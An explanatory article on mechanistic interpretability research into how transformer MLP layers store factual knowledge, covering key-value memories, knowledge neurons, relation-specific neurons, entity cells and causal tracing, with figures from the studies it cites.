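# How MLP layers store facts in transformer language models, and why that storage is hard to read neuron by neuron

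## What is an MLP layer, and what would it mean for one to store a fact?

A language model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without consulting a database. It relies on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward layer, which processes each position separately. Researchers usually call the feedforward layer an MLP layer, after the multilayer perceptron, an old and simple type of neural network. Many researchers think MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge, but these layers are hard to interpret because their individual units often respond to several unrelated things.

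### From the prompt to the answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary. In "The capital of France is" each of the five words is typically one token. An embedding table supplies a vector of d numbers for each token, where d runs from about a thousand in small models to more than ten thousand in very large ones. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. Every attention layer and every MLP layer takes the current vector as input, computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the vector after ℓ blocks as a plain sum:

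h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the embedding, and the formula leaves out the normalisation steps, which mostly rescale the vectors.

An attention layer contains several heads. At the position of "is", each head computes a weight for every position up to that one and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. A head that puts most of its weight on "France" brings information about France to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The MLP layer has no access to other positions, so it works on what attention has already brought in. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a head brings together "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", and an MLP layer combines them into a representation of the bridge in San Francisco.

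After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at "is" into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Paris" gets the highest probability. Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the score for "Paris" splits into one contribution from each attention head and each MLP layer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

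One can also apply the unembedding matrix early, after each block, to see which token has the highest score at that depth. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, using GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, and a question about the capital of Poland. Nothing relevant appeared for the first several layers. At layer 18, the top token was "Poland". The MLP at layer 19 then added its update, and the top token became "Warsaw".

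### Inside the layer

An MLP layer consists of a matrix, a nonlinear function and another matrix. With x for the residual-stream vector at one position, and leaving out constant terms,

MLP(x) = Vᵀ σ(Kx)

K and V each have m rows and d columns, and m is often four times d, so multiplying by K widens the vector to m numbers. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each number separately. It may be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smoother function such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses. Multiplying by Vᵀ brings the result back to d numbers, which are added to the residual stream. Without σ, the layer would reduce to a single linear map plus a constant, as *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) explains.

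The same formula can be written row by row. If kᵢ is the i-th row of K and vᵢ the i-th row of V, then

MLP(x) = σ(k₁·x) v₁ + σ(k₂·x) v₂ + … + σ(k_m·x) v_m

A neuron is one term of this sum. Its input vector kᵢ determines when it activates, because the dot product kᵢ·x is large when x points in a similar direction. The neuron then adds its output vector vᵢ to the residual stream, in proportion to the activation. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call the input vector a key and the output vector a value in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, the first close study of MLP layers as memories. The simplest way to store a fact would be a single neuron whose key matches only a vector meaning "France, and its capital comes next", and whose value raises the score of "Paris".

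The formula's keys and values can also be defined for the layer as a whole. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting and editing models, contrasts this reading with the neuron-by-neuron one. In the whole-layer reading, the key is the entire list of m activations, σ(Kx), and the matrix Vᵀ maps it to a value. A fact can then have a key and a value even if no neuron is specific to it. Methods that edit facts mostly rely on the whole-layer reading, whereas talk of "knowledge neurons" assumes the neuron-by-neuron one.

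Most current models use a gated variant with three matrices. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, write it as

MLP(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx))

where ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The family includes SwiGLU, the form in Llama 3. Neuron i now contributes (aᵢ·x) σ(gᵢ·x) bᵢ, with two input vectors instead of one: aᵢ and gᵢ are rows of A and G, and bᵢ is a column of B. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, simply treat the two input matrices together as the key, and the picture of a weighted sum of output vectors survives. One difference matters when reading neurons. A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector, but a gated neuron can add or subtract it, depending on the sign of aᵢ·x, so the two signs may go with different inputs and have opposite effects.

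In the standard design, MLP layers hold two thirds of a transformer's weights, not counting embeddings. Geva and colleagues count 8d² weights for the MLP in every block and 4d² for attention. In the model they studied, which has d = 1,024 and 16 layers, each MLP layer has 4,096 neurons and about 8.4 million weights. The proportion varies in newer designs. Llama 3 shares some attention matrices between heads, which reduces the number of attention weights. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, which consists of many smaller MLPs, only a few of which run on any given token.

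### What researchers look for, and with which tools

In most of this research, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (France, capital, Paris). Skills and explanations do not fit this form, and the experiments mostly leave them out.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. For example, one feature might be "this token names a country", and the further the vector at "France" extends in that feature's direction, the more strongly the model represents it. Researchers don't all agree on a definition. Barez and colleagues use a stricter one than usual, requiring that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and affect the model's behaviour.

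A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated properties. For example, one might respond to both European capitals and cooking instructions. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network that represented five features, each absent 90 percent of the time, in two dimensions, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This overlap causes interference, which means that activating one feature looks slightly like activating its neighbours.

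Researchers often study what activations represent by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from them. For example, they could train a probe on the vectors at many place names and test whether it can separate countries from cities. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Interventions address that gap. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. For example, a researcher can zero one neuron and check whether "Paris" is still the top answer. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run. In Ferrando and colleagues' illustration, inserting an MLP layer's output from one prompt into the run on another flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Both methods have weaknesses. Zeroing can push the model into states that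 never occur in normal use, and later layers sometimes compensate for what an ablation removed, so a component with a real role can look dispensable.

### Four meanings of "the MLP stores the fact"

Saying that an MLP layer stores a fact can mean that the layer's weights contain the information, that the model cannot recall the fact without the layer, that changing the layer changes the answer, or that an identifiable part of the layer corresponds to that one fact. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

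Garcia and colleagues define containment precisely. Suppose every fact has a query vector q and an answer vector. An MLP stores a set of facts if, for every q in the set, the dot product of MLP(q) with the right answer vector is larger than with any other answer vector in the vocabulary. This definition covers only inputs and outputs, so it allows for one neuron per fact or for every neuron contributing a little to all of them. The number of facts that fit into a layer in this sense can be derived mathematically and depends on how the layer spreads them. Containment does not guarantee recall. When Garcia and colleagues placed such an MLP behind an attention layer, accuracy lagged until the dot products for the right answers exceeded the others by a clear margin, because attention supplies only noisy versions of the query vectors.

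Something similar happens in full-sized models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. It counted the fact as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them with subject and answer reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the 2,150 facts. Without intermediate reasoning, they still could not recall 25 to 33 percent. The tests measured only behaviour, so they show that the facts are somewhere in the weights but not which layers hold them.

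Ablation can test whether a model needs a layer, but a layer can be necessary for reasons other than holding the fact. If an early MLP layer helps to recognise "France" as a country, removing it may spoil every answer about France. In another example, Merullo and colleagues took the update that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and used it to replace the MLP outputs of several late layers while the model processed meaningless text. The text repeated a few random words and the name of another country, and stopped just before the name was due again. Where the pattern called for "China", the model then gave "Beijing". The right capital ranked first for only 21 percent of countries and territories. Even so, the update seems to have carried something closer to "go from the country to its capital" than the particular fact about Poland, and the link between Poland and Warsaw must have lain at least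 partly elsewhere.

Whether a model needs particular neurons for a fact also depends on how the question is asked. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads that a model needs for one fact in one question format, such as multiple choice or filling in a blank. They tested countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, an open model. Zeroing such a set lowered accuracy on the fact and format it was found for by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. A model can therefore lose a fact for one kind of question and keep it for another, so a claim that it needs certain neurons for a fact should specify the kind of question.

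The claim that changing the layer changes the answer is the easiest to demonstrate, but perhaps also the easiest to read too much into. An MLP layer can add almost any vector to the residual stream, so a suitable change to its weights can produce a new answer whether or not the old answer came from that layer. Benz and colleagues edited a middle layer of GPT-2 XL so that it gave Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. In the original model, tokens connected with South Africa first appeared among the leading candidates at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. In this one example, the edited model evidently computed the new answer differently from how the original model computed the old one.

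The most demanding claim is that some part of the layer corresponds to one fact. Changing that part should affect the fact, whatever the form of the question, and leave other facts unchanged. Elhelo and colleagues' sets come fairly close, but they include attention heads as well as neurons, and each set works for only one question format. In a coarser test, Hong and colleagues switched off between 10 and 50 percent of the output vectors in all but the first five layers. They compared the damage to questions about one Wikipedia subject with the damage to unrelated questions. The damage was more selective in the more capable of their 20 models. This is evidence of specialisation by subject, which is a much weaker claim than one neuron storing one fact.

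### Why neurons are the natural first unit

To find parts of the layer that correspond to facts, we first need a way to divide it. The m activations form a vector, which we can describe along any set of axes. The neurons are one such set, and there is a mathematical reason to prefer them.

Ferrando and colleagues explain the role of the nonlinearity by imagining the layer without it. One could then rotate the vector between the two matrices in any way, build the reverse rotation into the second matrix, and get exactly the same output, so the choice of neurons would be arbitrary. An elementwise nonlinearity prevents this, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose their inputs are 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If one rotates the pair by 45 degrees first, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the reverse rotation gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). With ReLU one can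 still reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input vector and halve its output vector, but neither change mixes neurons together.

Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A feature that lies along a neuron's axis gets its own threshold, so training favors features that line up with neurons. For the same reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained its probes on activations taken immediately after the nonlinearity.

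No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so its axes are arbitrary in theory, but trained models show a slight preference for particular axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual coordinates matched across 12 models had an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small but appeared in every pair of models, and it mostly developed during training. The MLP layers may be one source of it, if a few neurons supply most of what a given coordinate receives.

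However, a privileged axis need not have a single meaning. The nonlinearity makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron represents, and it encourages features to align with neurons. But if a model has more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

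## Do single neurons hold single facts?

If a neuron holds one fact, the texts that activate it most should have that fact in common. Geva and colleagues looked for such texts in their 16-layer model, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 out of 65,536, and measured how strongly each neuron activated after every word of every sentence in the training text. For each neuron, graduate students in language processing then read the 25 sentence beginnings with the highest activations and noted any pattern shared by at least three. They labelled a pattern shallow if it was a repeated word or phrase, and semantic if it was a common topic or meaning.

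The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one neuron in layer 1 activated on fragments ending in "substitutes", whether the word referred to football players or other replacements. From layer 10 upwards, the patterns depended more on meaning. A neuron in layer 13 responded to time ranges such as opening hours, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows.

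None of the published examples is a fact with a subject, a relation and an answer. The closest is a neuron in layer 10 that responded to membership of any kind, including being in an Indian delegation or on a list of films. Some neurons also mixed meanings. Most of the top fragments for one neuron in layer 5 ended in "press", but some were about pressing buttons in a video game and others about journalists. We can also learn little from the 25 fragments that activate a neuron most strongly about its weaker activations, which are far more numerous.

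### Which words a neuron promotes

Geva and colleagues also applied the unembedding matrix to each neuron's output vector to see which word the neuron promotes most. If a neuron stored a rule of the form "after this kind of text comes this word", its top-scoring word should match the word that followed the text fragment that activated it most. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the match rate rose, up to 3.5 percent. Chance would give 0.0004 percent, so the matches were not just coincidence, but the large majority of neurons showed no match even in the upper layers. The matches the paper lists are mostly stock phrases, such as "part" after "in large" and "line" after "one ship of the".

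Even when a neuron favoured a particular word, the layer as a whole usually favoured a different one. Between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top word for the layer's summed output was not the top word of any single neuron. The exceptions often involved very common words, such as "the" and "of", or inputs only a few words long.

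A later study found that output vectors make more sense as promoting groups of words. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, began with the effect of one neuron on one word. Let cᵢ be the neuron's activation, vᵢ its output vector and e_w the unembedding vector of word w. Before the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one, adding the neuron's output multiplies the probability of w by

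exp(cᵢ (e_w·vᵢ))

The dot product e_w·vᵢ depends only on the weights, so each neuron's ranking of the vocabulary is fixed. The activation cᵢ depends on the input and determines how strongly that ranking applies.

Graduate students read the 30 words each neuron promoted most, for 160 neurons in the Wikipedia model and 120 in the smallest GPT-2, and looked for groups of at least four related words. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1 percent of the words belonged to such a group, compared with 22.7 percent for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37 and 16 percent. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". The groups also had some practical use, since increasing the activations of ten chosen neurons reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost 50 percent.

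A neuron that promotes words for drinks can help complete many sentences, but it doesn't hold any one of the facts they express. Both studies started with neurons and examined what they respond to or promote. Finding the neurons behind a given fact requires starting with the fact and searching for the neurons.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues carried out such a search and introduced the term "knowledge neuron". They used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Their version has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", they wanted to know how much each neuron contributes, at the blank, to the probability of "Dublin".

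Their measure uses a technique called integrated gradients. Let w be a neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let P(z) be the probability of the correct answer when one sets that activation to z and leaves the other neurons alone. The neuron's score is

score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. The slope at the normal activation alone could mislead. If the model is already almost certain of "Dublin", small changes to the neuron hardly affect the probability, even if the neuron is the reason for that certainty. So the method raises the activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the slopes along the way, in 20 steps. Because only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), the amount of probability that the model would lose if one zeroed that neuron.

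For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. Some of these neurons might respond to the prompt's wording or grammar, so the researchers repeated the search with other phrasings of the same question, nearly nine per relation on average, and kept only the neurons that appeared for most of them. They first required a neuron to appear for 70 percent of the phrasings, then raised or lowered that threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons was between two and five.

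Across 27,738 facts and 34 relations, this procedure left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. The number is small partly because the procedure adjusts its threshold to reach it. The overlap between the sets is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with only 0.09 for two facts with different relations. So almost a third of the neurons found for Ireland's capital might also be found for another country's capital, and those neurons cannot be specific to Ireland.

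Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 percent. Zeroing neurons chosen only for high activation lowered it by 1.47 percent. These changes are relative, so if BERT gave "Dublin" a probability of 60 percent, an average drop would leave it at about 43 percent, which could easily still be the highest. The test also partly repeats the selection, because the knowledge neurons were selected for high scores, and a high score already means that zeroing the neuron lowers the probability of the answer.

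A more independent test used sentences from web searches. The neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject. For Ireland, the strongest activations came from sentences stating that Dublin is the capital, and the weakest from sentences that merely mentioned both places. The neurons therefore seem to respond to the relation as well as to the names. A harder test would have included sentences about other countries' capitals, which could have distinguished neurons for Ireland's capital from neurons for capitals in general.

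### What else the method finds

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same procedure in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* to look for the neurons in BERT behind a rule of grammar. English requires "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. The researchers tested 283 combinations of determiner and noun, each in 1,000 sentences. One neuron appeared for 93 percent of the combinations with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that". Another appeared for every combination with "these" or "those". Both were in the upper layers, where the procedure also finds knowledge neurons.

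Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", which were not used in the search, so the neuron appears to have a general role in marking plurals. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and only approximates the grammatical rule.

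In both cases, the effects on the model's actual choices were small. Changing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2 percent of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests on two other models in which changing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Based partly on further tests of an editing method called ROME, they conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

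Accepting that conclusion depends on what one means by knowledge, since a reliable link between "capital of Ireland" and "Dublin" is also a pattern of word use. The experiment more firmly supports the narrower point that finding a few influential neurons for a fact does not show that they are devoted to that fact. The same method also finds a few influential neurons for a rule that applies to thousands of nouns.

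The filtering across phrasings hid another problem. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, compared the neurons that the search finds for each phrasing separately, in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For every fact they computed a consistency score:

consistency = (neurons found for at least two phrasings) / (neurons found for any phrasing)

In Llama 3 8B, 77 percent of facts fell below the consistency threshold under all three search methods, compared with 42 percent in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the choice of threshold, but consistency was low even above it. The facts that counted as consistent in Llama 3 had average scores between 0.16 and 0.19, so more than four fifths of the neurons found for such a fact typically appeared for only one phrasing.

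Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of these neurons to zero. When they erased the neurons found for one phrasing in Llama 3, the effect on other phrasings scored 0.30 out of 1 for consistent facts and only 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings at once raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text. The weak effect across phrasings fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that the components a model needs for a fact differ between question formats.

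Chen and colleagues propose that, for most facts, the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that attention determines which of them become active, which they call query localization. When they weakened the strongest attention connections, the activations of the query's neurons fell much more than those of other neurons. An MLP layer receives information about other words only through attention, so some effect of this kind is expected. Their evidence that the model relies on different neurons for different phrasings of a fact supports the proposal more strongly.

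### Influence without storage

A neuron can also affect the probability of an answer without favouring that answer. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) used the method of Dai and colleagues to rank neurons in the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 MLP layers for 20 factual prompts, with answers such as Paris, Jupiter and Au (the symbol for gold). Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. If the top neurons stored the facts, they should have differed from prompt to prompt.

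Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh argues that these neurons push the prediction towards common function words such as "the" and "in". This often helps in ordinary text, but it competes with the answer when the prompt calls for a fact. On this view, integrated gradients measures influence, and a neuron can strongly influence the prediction of a fact that the model stores elsewhere.

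The rise in the answer's probability seems to conflict with the definition of the score, because zeroing a single neuron with a positive score must lower that probability. The rise suggests either that the top 20 included neurons with negative scores, or that zeroing 20 neurons at once has effects that zeroing each of them alone does not.

The sample is small, and it covers one layer of one small model. By the last layer the residual stream often already contains the right answer, so middle layers may behave differently. Balogh also leaves open whether the explanation applies to BERT, where facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. A further test with 160 prompts does support the claim about this layer. When Balogh added up the outputs of the layer's roughly 3,040 remaining neurons alone, the answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals.

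### Neurons for relations

The overlap between BERT's knowledge neurons suggested that some of them are associated with a relation, such as "capital of", more than with a single fact. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. They chose 12 relations, including a company's chief executive, a person's mother and a star's constellation. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well each neuron's average activation separated prompts about that relation from prompts about the others, and kept the top 3,000.

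To test these neurons on new subjects, Liu and colleagues set aside 50 facts per relation whose subjects had not been used in the search, and then zeroed the 3,000 neurons. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, whereas zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The neurons were not selected using the people or companies in the test, so their effect must come from something that facts with the same relation share.

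Three thousand is still a large number, although it is only about 0.4 percent of the units they searched in the 7B model. They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, counting every output of each of the MLP layer's three matrices. The number of neurons involved varied by relation. Zeroing only 50 cut accuracy on constellations from 80 to 50 percent, but with 50,000 zeroed, the model still answered about 20 percent of questions about occupations correctly.

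The neurons also seem to work together. For 103 test questions, the 7B model still gave the right answer with 1,000 neurons zeroed but failed with 3,000 zeroed. When Liu and colleagues zeroed only the additional 2,000, 25 of those answers changed. In most cases, then, the model failed only when both groups of neurons were zeroed.

Different relations also shared neurons. The sets for "mother" and "father" had 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common, though many of the same people appeared in both sets of prompts. The sets for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position shared 297 neurons, with almost no overlap in subjects. Zeroing one relation's neurons sometimes improved answers about another. The 7B model got better at answering questions about mothers in five of the 11 cases where another relation's neurons were zeroed.

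Neurons may also specialise by subject, more so in some models than in others. Hong and colleagues turned their test of switching off output vectors into a score that compares accuracy on questions about the chosen subject with accuracy on unrelated questions. Across 20 models, the score correlated at 0.92 with overall accuracy on their questions. It was higher for subjects with more Wikipedia page views, and in the Qwen1.5 family it rose from 0.019 in the smallest model to 0.184 in the largest. Part of this trend may arise simply because a model that answers few questions about a subject correctly has little accuracy to lose. Still, the trend suggests that highly specific neurons are most likely to be found for famous subjects in capable models.

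### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or other named thing. They found the strongest evidence so far for neurons with a very specific role. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience, that the brain might have a single cell for recognising one's grandmother.

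They wrote prompts that mention the same entity in different contexts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they standardised each activation using 399 general prompts. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's usual level. They then ranked all neurons in the model by a stability score:

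S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores highly if it activates strongly for the entity and by a similar amount in every prompt. The search covers every layer and keeps only the top neuron for each entity. Its prompts cover different questions about the same entity, whereas the search for knowledge neurons uses rephrasings of one question about one fact.

The researchers applied the search to 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. For 99 percent of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six layers. The top neuron for Barack Obama was in layer 2 (counting from 0), and most misspellings and variants of his name led to the same neuron. The neuron for Paris stayed the same when they wrote the name in other scripts.

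Yona and colleagues tested whether the model uses these neurons by multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 12.3 percent of its normal level on their scale, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 99.6 percent. Of the 200 neurons, 131 produced a similarly selective loss. This intervention is stronger than ablation because a factor of −3 makes the neuron subtract three times what it would normally add. The result therefore shows that the neuron can block recall of facts about one entity, but not that recall fails when the neuron is removed.

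The second experiment worked in the other direction. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's internal vector at X to an average over many entities. They then set the activation of the Obama neuron at that position to a value based on prompts that mention Obama. The test covered 109 questions that the model could answer when the question included the name. With the entity's own neuron activated, the correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3 percent of the questions. The figure was 1.8 percent both with the average vector alone and with another entity's neuron activated. Activating several of an entity's top neurons worked little better than activating one.

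That gap is too large to dismiss, but the 63.3 percent is probably somewhat too high. The researchers tried nine activation strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best result. They also checked only the first token of the answer. And they chose the entities for their popularity, so rarer ones may well lack such a neuron.

In the full list of neurons, some different entities also share a top neuron: Troy and Helen of Troy, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search measures activations at the end of the name, so these neurons may respond to the word more than the entity. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons and the neuron for Paris responds to the name in several scripts.

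The effect was much less consistent outside Qwen2.5-7B. Its instruction-tuned version kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of them still showed a selective loss. But this is the same model after further training, so it is not an independent confirmation. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again mostly in early layers, but the interventions had weaker and noisier effects. Yona and colleagues report these counts for four models from other families, next to Qwen2.5-7B:

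| Model | Entities with a selective loss (of 200) | Of those, entities that also passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo-7B had the highest success rate among the other families, but suppressing an entity's neuron in it also harmed recall of the control entity. In all four, different forms of a name led to the same neuron in at most half of the attempts. The reason for the differences is unclear, though Yona and colleagues suggest that training data may play a part. Some models may also spread each entity over several neurons, which a search for a single top neuron would tend to miss.

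### How a neuron can give access to an entity without containing its facts

In the injection experiment, one neuron helped the model answer different questions about the same entity. But a neuron has only one output vector, so it adds the same vector whether the question is about Obama's wife or his birthplace. Something else must turn that vector into "Michelle" in one case and "Hawaii" in the other, so we can't conclude from the experiment that the neuron contains all those answers.

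A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose that an early neuron adds a direction meaning "Obama" to the residual stream, and that a question about marriage adds another direction meaning "spouse". Once attention has brought both to the same position, a neuron in a later layer could compute

ReLU(o + s − 1.5)

where o is 1 if the "Obama" direction is present and 0 otherwise, and s does the same for "spouse". The result is 0.5 if both are present and zero if either is missing. If this later neuron's output vector promotes "Michelle", then it holds the link between the question and the answer. Another late neuron could combine "Obama" with "birthplace" and promote "Hawaii".

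In this example, suppressing the early neuron would remove every answer about Obama, and activating it in place of a name would make them all available again. Both effects match what Yona and colleagues observed. They similarly describe entity cells as access points to facts that the model stores in a more distributed way. The cells' early position is also consistent with this interpretation, since it leaves more than 20 layers in which to look up the answers.

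Relation-specific neurons could supply the other half of the combination. If a neuron helps a model answer questions about the mothers of people who weren't used to select it, it probably doesn't store those mothers' names. It may represent the "mother" relation, or help with a step that all such questions require. The update that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium seemed to be a general step of this kind.

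Real models are more complicated than the example. A late neuron for "Obama and spouse" would be a neuron for a single fact, and the work on knowledge neurons gives little reason to expect one for every fact. Many neurons could each respond to part of the combination and add a little to the score of "Michelle", as the cumulative losses in Llama 2 suggest.

The early neuron's output vector could also contain more than a label. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector has 3,584 numbers, enough to encode several attributes of Obama, such as "politician", "American" and perhaps even "married to Michelle". Later layers would then only need to select the attribute that answers the question. Suppressing or activating the neuron cannot show whether later layers select the attribute or look it up, because the answers would disappear and return together in either case. Distinguishing the two requires tracing the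 vector at the entity's name through the later layers to find where the answer first appears.

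## Which layers take part in recalling a fact, and are they only MLP layers?

Activating one early neuron in Qwen2.5-7B can make facts about Obama available, but more than 20 layers still follow before the model answers. To study those layers, researchers change the internal vectors at particular positions and depths and measure the effect on the answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known method of this kind.

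### Causal tracing

GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To trace this fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model in three ways. In the clean run, they changed nothing and saved the vector at every position after every layer. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which removed much of the information about the subject. In the third kind of run, they added the noise again but put one saved vector back in its place and let the model continue from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector must carry information that the noise had removed. The size of the recovery is the vector's indirect effect:

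indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and one vector restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Meng and colleagues measured this effect for every position and layer, and averaged it over 1,000 facts that the model knew. The correct answer had an average probability of 27 percent, which the noise lowered by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

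A vector in the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result alone doesn't distinguish MLP layers from attention layers. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. The well-known peak in the middle MLP layers therefore describes the effect of restoring ten layers together, rather than any single layer.

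In a further test, they restored a vector at the last subject token but kept the MLP outputs at that position corrupted. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not produce this difference between layers. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to make an essential change to the subject's vector, which is complete by the layers above them.

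Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers respond to the subject by adding stored properties of it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact, and tested this by using their editing method, ROME, to rewrite facts in a single layer.

The strongest effect is sometimes at an earlier subject token than the last, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" or "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". But the general pattern has held up well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models, including diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The early site again depended mainly on MLP layers and the late site on attention. In *Too Late to Recall* (2025), models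 that had to recognise an entity in a picture had no early site, although the language models inside them did when given the entity's name as text.

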